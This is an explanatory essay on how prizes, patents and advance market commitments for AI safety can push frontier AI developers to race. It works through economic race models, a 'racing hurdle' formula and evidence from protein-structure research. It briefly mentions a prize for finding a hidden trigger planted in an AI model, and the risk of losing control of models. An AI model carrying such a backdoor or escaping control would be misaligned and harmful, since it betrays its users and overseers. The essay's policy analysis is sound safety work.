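# Designing rewards for AI developers that do not incentivize racing

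## Patents, prizes and the race between AI developers

Governments, companies and charities have long promised rewards for future inventions. The British government, for example, offered a prize in 1714 for a method of measuring longitude. Patents, which protect an inventor from copying for some years, also reward invention but don't need a sponsor to fund them. Such rewards often go to whoever succeeds first. Haste does little harm when the invention is a navigational instrument, but it can do more in artificial intelligence (AI), because a developer in a hurry can skip safety work, and an unsafe system may harm people who had no part in building it.

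A charitable fund that wants safer AI could offer $1 billion to the first team to solve the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to reliably pursue the aims its makers intend. In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney considers a grand prize of "perhaps billions" of dollars, which a diverse panel of safety researchers would release only if they agreed, with a high degree of certainty, that someone had succeeded.

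The most likely winners include frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build the most capable AI models. They have the staff and the computing power, and they can test a method on new models before anyone else sees them. A developer that wanted the prize would have a reason to build its next model sooner, so that it could test on it, and to declare success early. The fund would then have paid for faster AI development as well as safety research, and it could not easily tell how much of each.

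The billion in this example is a first-finisher reward, which a sponsor pays only or mainly to whoever reaches the goal first. Such a reward can encourage a race, in which each developer earns more by finishing before its rivals and so goes faster than the developers would choose if they could decide together.

### Why inventors need a reward at all

Competitive markets tend to pay too little for new ideas. *Innovation inducement prizes*, Williams's review of the economic literature, traces this to two features of ideas. Any number of firms can use the same idea, whereas an hour of labour can go to only one. And once others know an idea, its inventor may find it hard to stop them from using it. Suppose a company spends $100 million to find a training method that stops AI models from deceiving their users. If rivals can work out the method from the finished product, they can offer the same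 safeguard without that expense, and competition pushes the price too low for the first company to recover its money. A company that foresees this may not start the research.

Safety work is at a further disadvantage because much of its benefit goes to people who never buy the product. Customers will pay for a model that writes good software, but few will pay extra to make strangers less likely to suffer a cyberattack.

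Copying is not always easy, though. Williams points out that some inventors can hold off rivals without legal protection, for instance by moving first. For frontier AI, such advantages matter more than patents.

### Patents, prizes, grants and purchase commitments

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to sell an invention for a fixed number of years. Without competitors, the inventor can charge more than the product costs to make, and the extra profit is the reward. The high price also stops some people from buying the product even though they value it at more than it costs to make. Economists call this lost benefit deadweight loss.

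An inducement prize is a sum that a sponsor promises to whoever meets a stated goal, unlike a Nobel Prize, which honours work that nobody specified beforehand. The Ansari X Prize went in 2004 to the first private team to fly to a height of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks in a spacecraft able to carry three people. A sponsor can also make payment depend on sales. In 1992 a group of electric utilities offered $30 million for an efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool won on technical merit the following year, but most of the money depended on selling at least 250,000 of the refrigerators by 1997. Sales fell short, and according to Williams, Whirlpool never received the prize.

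A grant pays for research before anyone knows the result. Researchers keep the money whether or not the idea works.

An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise to subsidize purchases of a product that does not yet exist, or that nobody yet supplies at scale, if it meets a specification. In Williams's example, a poor country pays $1 per vaccine treatment and sponsors add $15, up to a maximum number of treatments. In return, the maker promises to cap the price after the subsidy ends or license the technology to other manufacturers. If no country wants the vaccine, the sponsors pay nothing. Several governments and the Gates Foundation launched the first AMC in 2009, with $1.5 billion for a vaccine against pneumococcal disease.

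Grants are push funding, which pays for work beforehand. Patents, prizes and advance market commitments are pull funding, which pays for results. Delaney argues that with pull funding, the sponsor doesn't have to guess who will succeed and pays only for work that proved valuable. But researchers then bear the cost of failure, which some cannot afford. Pull funding can also encourage racing, because a team chasing a single prize can lose everything by finishing a day late, whereas a grant holder gains little by finishing a month before someone else. A sponsor can reduce this pressure by allowing more than one winner. Under the pneumococcal commitment, for example, four manufacturers made offers.

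### Speed and safety draw on the same resources

Training a frontier model uses many specialised chips for weeks or months. During that time, the company cannot use those chips to check whether its previous model deceives people or helps them write malicious software. Its engineers also can't spend the same hours on both training and testing. Even with more money, a company can shorten the testing period only to a limited extent.

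Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave an example when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), the company told investors that it had delayed training a new base model for more than a month while it strengthened its defences against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also warned them that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue. Outsiders seldom hear of such decisions. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, imagines one in which customers have a delivery date, the company has reserved computing capacity, the safety team wants more tests, and the finance chief sees the quarter's revenue slipping. Sharma advises boards to work out what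 a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch, so they know whether they can afford to use the safeguards they have adopted.

A serious AI failure would hurt far more people than the developer's customers and shareholders. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the technology it sells, and doubted whether the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is poor evidence of how large the danger is, although few companies warn prospective shareholders that their product might cause human extinction.

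The size of the risk also depends on what developers do. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what goes on inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong, all of which takes time.

Three political economists, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, have modelled firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* summarises the results. In the model, as more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety. A firm that drops out gives up its chance of winning and still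 suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe, so firms may keep racing even when the expected value of reaching AGI has become negative. If one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

These conclusions assume that firms see enormous value in being first, but they fit fairly well with what developers have recently said and done. In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up, and wrote that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom. A month later, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would not slow down alone, and that it would let outside evaluators work inside the company but wanted the other measures to bind the whole industry.

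In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that AI developers are in a race but distrusts Anthropic as the source of that diagnosis, because Anthropic was winning at the time. A leading company can gain from a rule that keeps every company in its current position. But Karpf also notes that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably, and under the race model, companies behind the leader might also have reason to want a common limit.

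Speed and safety do not always conflict. Amodei has long argued that developers can be made to compete on safety, in what the September essay calls a "race to the top". In the Chicago model, giving firms more resources can improve safety when there are only a few of them, because each can then put more into both speed and safety. So a sponsor cannot assume that paying a developer will make it safer or faster without looking at the terms of the payment and the developer's rivals.

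### What frontier developers compete for

The biggest reward for being first is commercial leadership, which no sponsor offers. Frontier developers compete for it and for the customers, capital, and skilled researchers and engineers it brings. Karpf describes "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash" and cites Anthropic's boast of a $30 trillion potential market.

The sums involved are already large. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as about $17 billion. By then it had promised to spend $895.4 billion on purchases and leases, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), and expected to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion for computing. Investors had put in $141 billion, and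 Mowshowitz calculates that the company still had $131 billion of it.

A company facing bills of that size needs to keep attracting customers, and customers go to whichever company has the best model. Anthropic's sales grew by 45% over the three months. Mowshowitz considers this disappointing and attributes it partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared badly with those of its rivals. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

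A developer's lead can be short. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, and also covered new models from SpaceXAI and Meta. By 28 October, less than sixteen weeks later, Mowshowitz was naming a successor, Astra, as one reason for Anthropic's weak quarter. Anthropic responded with Claude Fable 5.2, which was out by 12 November, when *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) listed it among the week's big stories. The month or more that Anthropic gave to protecting its weights was a large concession because it was over a quarter of the time between these two generations of OpenAI's models.

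Outsiders can also cause delays. Before the July release, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess what the model could do.

Patents play a small part in the race between AI developers. Four or more companies sell competing frontier models released within months of one another, which would hardly be possible if any developer held and enforced a patent on the essential techniques. Developers instead guard their weights, their methods and their head start. A head start works partly like a drug company's patent, because while it lasts the leader can win customers it would otherwise have to share. The economics of patents therefore applies to frontier AI by analogy, but the analogy fails in at least one important respect. The length of a lead depends on how fast competitors progress, whereas a legislature decides how long a patent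 lasts.

### Frontier developers, toolmakers and outside researchers

A sponsor who wants safer AI can pay frontier developers directly. They have the models, and OpenAI has argued that developers like itself are uniquely placed to do safety research that needs large-scale computing. But a badly designed reward can also do the most harm when it goes to these developers, because the staff and chips they would use to win it also build their next models, and because they could spend the prize money on developing AI faster.

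Cash alone may not influence these developers much either way. At its third-quarter rate of sales, Anthropic earns about $184 million in revenue a day, so the fund's $1 billion equals about five and a half days of revenue. A reward that brought customers or a lead over rivals would influence such a company far more, and would be correspondingly more dangerous if it went to the first to finish.

Suppliers of safety tools make equipment or software that developers and governments can use to control AI systems. Delaney proposes an advance market commitment for devices that would convert a data centre so that it could run existing AI models but not train new ones. If suppliers raced to build such a device, it would arrive sooner without bringing forward any frontier model. Rewards for suppliers therefore carry less risk of speeding up AI development than rewards for developers, but they still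 carry some, because a tool that makes powerful models easier to control may also persuade a developer that it can release the next one sooner.

The money could also go to a third group, researchers who work independently or at universities and non-profit organisations. They cannot build frontier models, so a prize would do little to help them speed up frontier development. Delaney suggests limiting some alignment prizes to work done outside the frontier companies, because cash motivates these researchers more. Small sums do attract them. For example, the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 to people who could find a hidden trigger planted in an AI model. Competition among researchers can cause a different kind of harm, because they may keep early results and failed attempts to themselves, so that several teams repeat the same work. To reduce this, Delaney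 suggests smaller prizes for partial results, on condition that the winners share those results.

Grants are the other way to reach outside researchers, but the existing funds are tiny compared with the industry. Business Today (2026) reports that OpenAI helped bring the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project fund to more than £27 million ($34 million). Anthropic's customers pay the company that much in under five hours. The AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up with several philanthropic partners in 2023, has a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

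A single prize can pay more than one kind of recipient. In October 2026 the non-profit SFC offered between $5 million and $20 million to non-governmental bodies that get frontier developers to help inspect one another's safety before they deploy a model (杨, 2026, *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金*). An independent auditor starts and supervises each inspection, and the inspected developer agrees to give access. A rival developer works for the auditor as a contractor, lending experts and computing power. The prize goes to the non-governmental body, but some of the money may reach a frontier developer as payment for checking a competitor's work. That payment does not depend on which developer has the more advanced model.

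## How a reward changes the choice between speed and safety

A reward makes a developer hurry if finishing a little sooner brings more of it. Economists studied this problem for patents around 1980. In November 2026 Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published a formula for frontier AI that a sponsor can use to compare two rewards of the same size.

### What patent races cost the other runners

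In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Loury (1979) imagined identical firms trying to make the same invention. Each spends a sum at the start, and spending more makes it more likely to succeed in any given month. The first to succeed takes the whole reward, even if another firm spent more.

Suppose two firms compete for a reward worth $1 billion, and each has a success rate of 0.5 a year. On average, either firm alone would take two years to succeed, and with both working the first success comes after one year. A firm's expected reward is $1 billion multiplied by its own success rate and divided by the sum of both firms' success rates and the discount rate. With a discount rate of 5% a year, each firm expects $476 million before costs.

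If one firm raises its rate to 0.6, its expected reward goes up by $45.5 million and its rival's goes down by $41.4 million. Together the two firms gain only $4.1 million, which comes from the invention arriving about a month earlier. Yet the first firm will pay for the extra speed if it costs less than $45.5 million, and its rival can reason the same way.

Loury showed that firms competing to invent something first each spend more on research than is best for them as a group, because each ignores the loss it causes its rivals. As more firms join, each spends less, but their total effort rises and the invention comes sooner. If each added dollar of a firm's research is at first more productive than the last, too many firms also enter.

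Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed one assumption by having firms pay running costs until one of them wins. An additional rival then makes each firm spend at a higher rate. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, cautions that this does not flatly contradict Loury, since Loury's model concerns a lump sum and Lee and Wilde's a rate of spending. A firm can spend faster and still spend less in total, because the race ends sooner. AI developers have both kinds of cost, since they commit to data centres years ahead and pay salaries every month. In both models a new rival makes the industry as a whole go faster, although only in Lee and Wilde's does it make each existing firm work harder.

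It is harder to tell whether the industry moves faster than is best for society. Loury's comparison leaves out any benefits of the invention that the winner can't collect, which could justify more speed if they are large. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, concluded only that competition in research can push innovation past the social optimum. Duplicated research also has some value, because several attempts raise the chance that one works. Tandon accepts this in *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, but finds that competing firms may still duplicate too much.

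Few researchers have checked these models against data. Belleflamme (2013) explains in *Patent races* that real patent races are hard to identify because firms file patents for many reasons besides beating a rival. So the models are more useful for understanding what makes firms hurry than for estimating how much they hurry.

### When going faster means taking less care

In the patent models, a firm goes faster by spending more money, but an AI developer can also go faster by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this choice. Each team has some ability to build AI and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a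 disaster that is equally bad for every team.

How much risk a team will take depends on how much it minds a rival winning. Armstrong and colleagues call this enmity and write it as e. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that abilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum μ, and that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth its safety level s multiplied by e. But with n teams, it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, lowering its safety only adds 0.01 to the probability of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that figure exceeds 1, the team chooses full safety.

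With μ and enmity (e) both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50%. With four teams it is 75%. Halving enmity lowers the probability to 50% for four teams and to zero for two. A sponsor can do little about how developers feel about each other, but enmity in this model also includes the difference in payoff between winning and losing. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) show in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that this difference shrinks when the winner has to give away part of its profits.

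Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with μ and e equal to 1, the probability of disaster under their formulas is 50% when no team knows any abilities, and 67% when each team knows only its own ability or when every team knows all of them. A leader that can see a rival close behind will cut its safety to stay in front. The other results also have exceptions. For example, adding teams makes the race safer if each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than risk-taking, because a weak team that takes risks is then less likely to win.

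The result about information depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model races between states in which luck sometimes decides the winner. They call a race decisive if a small lead makes victory much more likely, and they find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. When luck matters a lot, publishing every state's abilities makes the race safer than letting each state know only its own, because states that learn they are far apart compete less. Fear of a rival that is actually far behind can also drive a race. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

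Vickers found that firms in a patent race with several stages compete hardest when they are close together. A reward for finishing first is therefore most dangerous when developers are nearly level, as frontier developers are now.

### The racing hurdle

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) defines the racing hurdle as how much safer a one-month delay must make the world before a racing developer will accept it. The higher the hurdle, the more safety the developer will give up to save a month.

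Gan's race covers what forecasters call the takeoff period, which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to put into making its models more capable. It devotes a fixed 5% to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers.

Going slower lowers risk because developers reach each dangerous level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also raises risk because they spend more months at that level. With Gan's baseline numbers, the first effect is larger, so delay makes a catastrophe less likely. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the future value of all of them.

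The formula uses five quantities:

- **V**, the value of a month, is the amount of risk that disappears if every developer takes one month longer.
- **N** is the number of developers in the race.
- **r** is the discount rate, the percentage by which a developer values money less for each month it has to wait.
- **κ** (kappa) is the contest sensitivity, which measures how much a month's head start raises a developer's odds of winning the commercial prize. With κ = 0.075, a month's lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 1.08 and a year's lead multiplies them by 2.5.
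- **π** (pi) is the prize share, the part of the industry's total value at stake that goes only to the winner of the race.

Gan measures risk as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole period. A 75% probability of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. Gan's statement that a month is worth 1% means that a month's delay lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.01.

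Suppose three developers are evenly matched. If there is no catastrophe, each will be worth $100 billion, and the winner will be worth $300 billion more. The industry's total value is then $600 billion. Half of that goes only to the winner, so π = 0.5. Each developer has $100 billion plus a one-in-three chance of the extra $300 billion, so its expected stake is $200 billion.

One of them now considers taking a month longer while the other two carry on as before.

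1. **The cost of waiting.** At r = 0.25% a month, receiving $200 billion a month later costs the developer $0.5 billion.
2. **The cost of falling behind.** From a level start, a month's delay lowers its chance of winning by κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or 1.67 percentage points. Losing that much of a $300 billion prize costs $5 billion, which is 2.5% of its stake. For any number of developers, this cost as a fraction of the stake is κ(N − 1)π/N.
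3. **The benefit of more safety.** Only one developer in three has slowed down, so the hazard falls by V/3 and not by the full V. The developer's own stake becomes safer by that much. Its rivals' stakes do too, but it doesn't count their gain.

The developer accepts the delay if the benefit is at least as large as the two costs, that is, if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the racing hurdle:

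V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

In the example, the costs come to 2.75% of the stake and the developer counts only a third of the safety benefit, so V must reach three times 2.75%, or about 8.3% a month. The ordinary cost of waiting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this. Another 0.50 points arise because two thirds of the safety benefit goes to rivals, and the contest for the commercial prize adds the remaining 7.5 points.

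Under a common rule, which binds every developer to the same limit on capability research, all three arrive a month later. Nobody's odds of winning change, and the hazard falls by the full V. It is in the developers' joint interest to accept the delay if V is at least r, or 0.25%. If the probability of catastrophe starts at 75%, lowering it by less than a tenth of a percentage point would be enough for them to agree to a month's delay, whereas racing developers would refuse unless the delay lowered it by more than two points.

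In the table, as in the example, the winner's extra value is three times what each developer is worth without it. The hurdle rises with the number of developers, even though each added developer lowers the winner's share of the total.

| Developers | Prize share (π) | Cost of waiting | Benefit that goes to rivals | Contest | Racing hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.25% | 0.25% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
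| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25% | 0.50% | 7.5% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.25% | 0.75% | 9.6% | 10.6% |

Three racing developers put half of their computing power into capability research and get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule that suits them best, they nearly stop capability research, giving it only 0.06% of their computing power. The takeoff period then lasts 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 6%. Under a milder rule that lets them take at most a year longer than in the race, the period lasts 30 months and the probability is 47%.

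A sponsor is unlikely to abolish the contest, but weakening it also helps. Halving κ lengthens the takeoff period to 29 months and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Halving π has the same effect, because the formula multiplies κ by π. Doubling κ makes developers put everything they can into capability research and raises the probability of catastrophe to 81%.

### How far to trust the numbers

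Gan's calibration is based on a hypothetical scenario, not data from real developers. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that the prize share is one half and that racing developers devote half of their computing power to capability research, then chose the κ that produces this behavior. At that level of research, a month is worth 8.3%. The other terms in the formula account for only 0.75%, so Gan attributed the remaining 7.5 points to the contest. That figure therefore follows from the assumed speed of the race. It also depends only on the product of κ and π, so a smaller prize and a sharper contest would fit the same race.

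The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on whether the contest is removed first or second. If Gan removes only the contest, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each developer count all the hazard that its own research adds, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The two forces strengthen each other, so whichever is removed first appears to matter more. Averaged over both orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

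The contest also matters less when the danger is smaller. When Gan repeated the calculation for a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, the racing hurdle fell to 1.7% a month, still nearly seven times the hurdle under a common rule. Removing the contest first closed 69% of the gap, and the average over both orders was 44%. If the probability is below about 12%, developers would want to go at least as fast as in the baseline race even without a prize for winning. A sponsor who thinks the danger is that small should expect much less from changing the terms of the contest.

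Another assumption is that time makes AI safer. If safety knowledge did not grow during a delay, a slower developer would only spend longer exposed to dangerous models, so developers would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. Very short takeoff periods are also a problem. If takeoff lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ reproduces the race that Gan assumed, and with κ kept at 0.075, developers race even harder.

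In Gan's model, developers each choose a pace at the start and keep to it, so they can't respond when a rival changes speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. If the risk of disaster is low, both race. At intermediate risk, they may both race or both hold back, and at high risk only holding back is stable. Developers who face a 75% chance of catastrophe and can see each other's progress might therefore race less than those in Gan's model. But Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models for a while, as AI developers do.

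The model includes only developers' gains and losses, and it leaves out their earnings during the takeoff period. It also leaves out the benefits users would get from earlier AI and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. The 0.25% is therefore the hurdle developers would choose together, and a government acting for the public might set a different one.

Because of these limits, the formula is a poor forecast of how fast developers will go, but a sponsor can still use it to see whether a reward favors speed or safety. For a given number of developers, a higher κ or π always raises the racing hurdle.

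### Testing a reward

A designer can evaluate any proposed reward by checking whether it raises or lowers the prize share or the contest sensitivity, or leaves both unchanged.

A reward that only the winner receives raises the prize share, π, and strengthens the incentive to race. In the dollar example, a sponsor who promises $30 billion to the first finisher raises π from 0.50 to 0.52 and the racing hurdle from 8.3% to 8.6%. If the sponsor instead splits the same $30 billion equally, paying each of the three developers $10 billion when it finishes, π falls from 0.50 to 0.48 and the hurdle from 8.3% to 7.9%, which slightly weakens the incentive to race.

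If the $1 billion charitable fund's prize were as sensitive to a head start as the commercial one, it would move the hurdle by only about 0.01 percentage points in either direction. But it could be more sensitive. To check, the designer can estimate a developer's expected gain from the reward for finishing a month sooner, divide it by the developer's expected stake, and multiply by the number of developers. If a month's lead raised a developer's chance of winning the $1 billion by 20 percentage points, the expected gain would be $200 million, and the prize would add about 0.3 percentage points to the hurdle. That is small compared with 8.3%, but larger than the whole hurdle under a common rule.

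Contest sensitivity depends on how long a lead lasts and how much it affects the outcome. According to Gan, arriving first matters less when customers can switch to a later model. A government that gave the developer of the best model an exclusive ten-year contract would raise κ, because a rival that caught up a month later could not take over the contract. It would probably raise π as well, since the contract is valuable and only one developer gets it. A short lead would matter less if the contract let the government change supplier whenever a better model appeared.

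When a reward raises one of the two quantities and lowers the other, the designer has to look at their product. For example, a reward that raises π by 10% but lowers κ by 20% reduces the product by 12%, which lowers the hurdle.

The designer also has to consider what a developer must do to win the reward. If the winner needs the newest model to do the research, a prize for safety research can raise π even when its rules don't refer to capability. A prize for people who have no frontier model of their own has little effect on either quantity.

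On 29 September 2026, five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls and outside audits but accepted no limit on speed. Gan expects the accord to leave the race as fast as before. The audits may still reduce risk by improving safety work, although developers in the model race somewhat faster when conditions are safer.

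## What happens to quality when the first finisher is rewarded

A team that keeps checking its work while a rival rushes to finish may lose the reward, so the race models predict that people will check less. Economists have rarely been able to measure this, because they need to know both how much competition a project faced and how well people carried it out. Structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, is one of the few fields that record both. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these records to test whether scientists who race to publish do worse work.

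### Why important projects can get less care

In Hill and Stein's model, two scientists have the same idea for a project. Each decides how much to invest in getting it started and, if that succeeds, how long to work before publishing. More time improves the work, though each extra month adds less than the one before. Neither scientist knows whether the other has started. Whoever publishes first gets the larger share of the credit, but the runner-up may get some.

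Another month of work is worthwhile if the gain in quality outweighs the delay and the added risk of coming second. Scientists therefore publish sooner when a rival is more likely, when rivals tend to start at about the same time, or when the gap in reward between first and second place is larger.

Some projects bring more credit than others, for instance because a protein matters for drug development. Hill and Stein call this a project's potential. Doubling the potential doubles the credit for finishing first and for finishing second, so it doesn't by itself change how long a scientist should work. But more scientists start projects with high potential, and each of them hurries because rivals are more likely, so the most important projects end up with the most rushed work.

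In the model, a sponsor who raises the rewards for first and second place by the same proportion makes people hurry only if this attracts more competitors. Widening the relative gap between the two rewards makes them hurry even if the number of competitors stays the same.

### Haste and quality in protein structures

Most structural biologists find a protein's shape by growing crystals of it, firing X-rays at them, and building a model of the atoms that fits the resulting pattern. Better crystals and a better fit both take time. The scientists then deposit the structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive whose software scores every structure the same way, so they can't exaggerate the quality of their work.

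Hill and Stein combined three of these scores into one index. Resolution measures how fine the detail in the X-ray data is. R-free measures how well the model fits data that the scientist set aside while building it. The third score counts how many of the protein's building blocks bend at implausible angles.

Hill and Stein estimated a project's potential by predicting how often other papers would cite its structure, using only facts that scientists knew beforehand, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They examined 16,215 newly solved structures from ordinary university and company laboratories, and compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

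High-potential projects were about 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race than low-potential projects, an increase of about 60% from a base of about 6%. A project was in a race if a second team deposited the same structure before the first team's became public. Scientists finished high-potential projects more than two months faster, compared with a usual time of about 1.8 years from X-ray data to deposit. The structures from high-potential projects were also about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size moves a structure from the middle of the ranking to the bottom quarter.

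These differences can matter to drug designers, who need detailed structures. About 35% of the laboratories' structures did not meet a commonly proposed threshold for resolution, and about 45% did not meet the threshold for R-free.

### Is competition the cause?

Differences in difficulty seem to explain little of the quality gap between important proteins and others. When Hill and Stein accounted for the size of each molecule, which strongly predicts quality, the gap shrank by only a tenth. They also compared projects led by the same senior scientist, in case careless scientists prefer important projects. The quality gap was still about 0.5 standard deviations, although the difference in completion time was no longer statistically significant.

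Structural-genomics groups provide a better test. Governments funded them to solve a wide variety of proteins and make the results available. These groups cared less about priority, and published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories. On low-potential proteins, both kinds of team did about equally good work. As potential rose, quality fell in both, but it fell about 0.4 standard deviations more in the ordinary laboratories. Hill and Stein attribute this extra fall to competition, since a protein that is hard to solve should be hard for everyone.

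This comparison also shows that speed alone isn't a sign of poor work. The structural-genomics groups deposited their structures over a year sooner on average than ordinary laboratories, partly because they seldom wrote a paper first. But they spent longer on high-potential proteins than on others, while ordinary laboratories did the opposite.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Quality fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation even in the structural-genomics groups. If those groups also worried about rivals, 0.4 is an underestimate. If important proteins are harder in ways that molecular size doesn't capture, 0.4 may be about right. It could also be too high, because the groups chose their own targets and may have picked the easier proteins among the important ones.

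Hill and Stein ran a survey experiment that asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results and randomly varied the details each one read. Those told that the project would probably appear in a leading journal put the chance of a rival at 72%, compared with 57% for those told to expect a middling journal. In a second scenario, scientists told that a rival was very likely planned to finish in 11 months, while those told that a rival was very unlikely planned to take 17.

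They also planned slightly fewer precautions. A score based on six precautions, such as proofreading and reviewing the analysis, fell by 3.4%. The two that matter most, repeating the key experiments and running additional ones, fell by 5% to 10%. When Hill and Stein asked scientists in other fields the same questions, rivalry shortened the planned time in every field and reduced precautions in most.

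Harder proteins cannot explain the survey results, because the scientists differed only by chance. But only about a tenth of the biologists whom Hill and Stein contacted replied, and people may not do what they say they would, whereas the archive records what scientists actually did. The survey and the archive have different weaknesses but support the same conclusion, so competition probably lowers quality, though by how much is less certain.

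### The cost of repeating the work

Other teams later closed about three quarters of the quality gap, as Hill and Stein found by replacing each structure with the best version anyone had deposited since. But a team that wants to improve a structure usually has to grow new crystals and start again, which costs most of what the original structure did.

Hill and Stein estimate that this repetition has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. The low figure assumes about 19,000 repeated structures at $80,000 each, and the high figure about 55,000 at $160,000 each. The high figure is hard to defend as a cost of racing, since it includes repeats that didn't improve on the original. Even the low figure assumes that none of the improved repeats would have been needed if the first scientists had worked carefully. Neither figure includes losses from the delay before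 a better version appeared, which averaged 3.1 years.

Rivalry also encourages effort, so Hill and Stein do not conclude that science needs less competition. They describe an old custom that limited the harm. Once a crystallographer had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left that person to solve the structure. Scientists still competed to grow the crystals, where success was uncertain and several attempts were useful, but the winner could then take as long as good work required. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved structures remained. A sponsor could revive the idea by letting the first team to pass an early test finish without rivals, although teams might then rush the test.

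### What second place is worth

In a companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured what scientists lose when a rival publishes first. They found 1,611 races in which at least two teams had deposited the same structure before any result became public. Since the losers had already finished their work, comparing them with the winners mostly reflects the value of being first.

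The losing papers received 21% fewer citations than the winning ones, or 44% of the combined total. They were also nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. This penalty is real, but far smaller than in the winner-take-all contests that many race models assume.

Scientists believe the penalty is much larger. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who expected a scooped paper to receive 59% fewer citations. The biologists estimated a 27% chance of being scooped between submission and publication, but the rate in the archive was about 3%.

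Such beliefs can change how long a team is willing to keep checking. Suppose two teams are level, and an extra month of checks lowers a team's chance of finishing first by 5 percentage points. If the winner gets 100 citations and the runner-up gets 79, each team can expect 89.5, and the extra month reduces that by about 1 citation, or 1.2%. A team that mistakenly thinks the runner-up gets only 41 will expect 70.5 and think the month reduces that by about 3 citations, or 4.2%. If the runner-up really got nothing, the reduction would be 10%.

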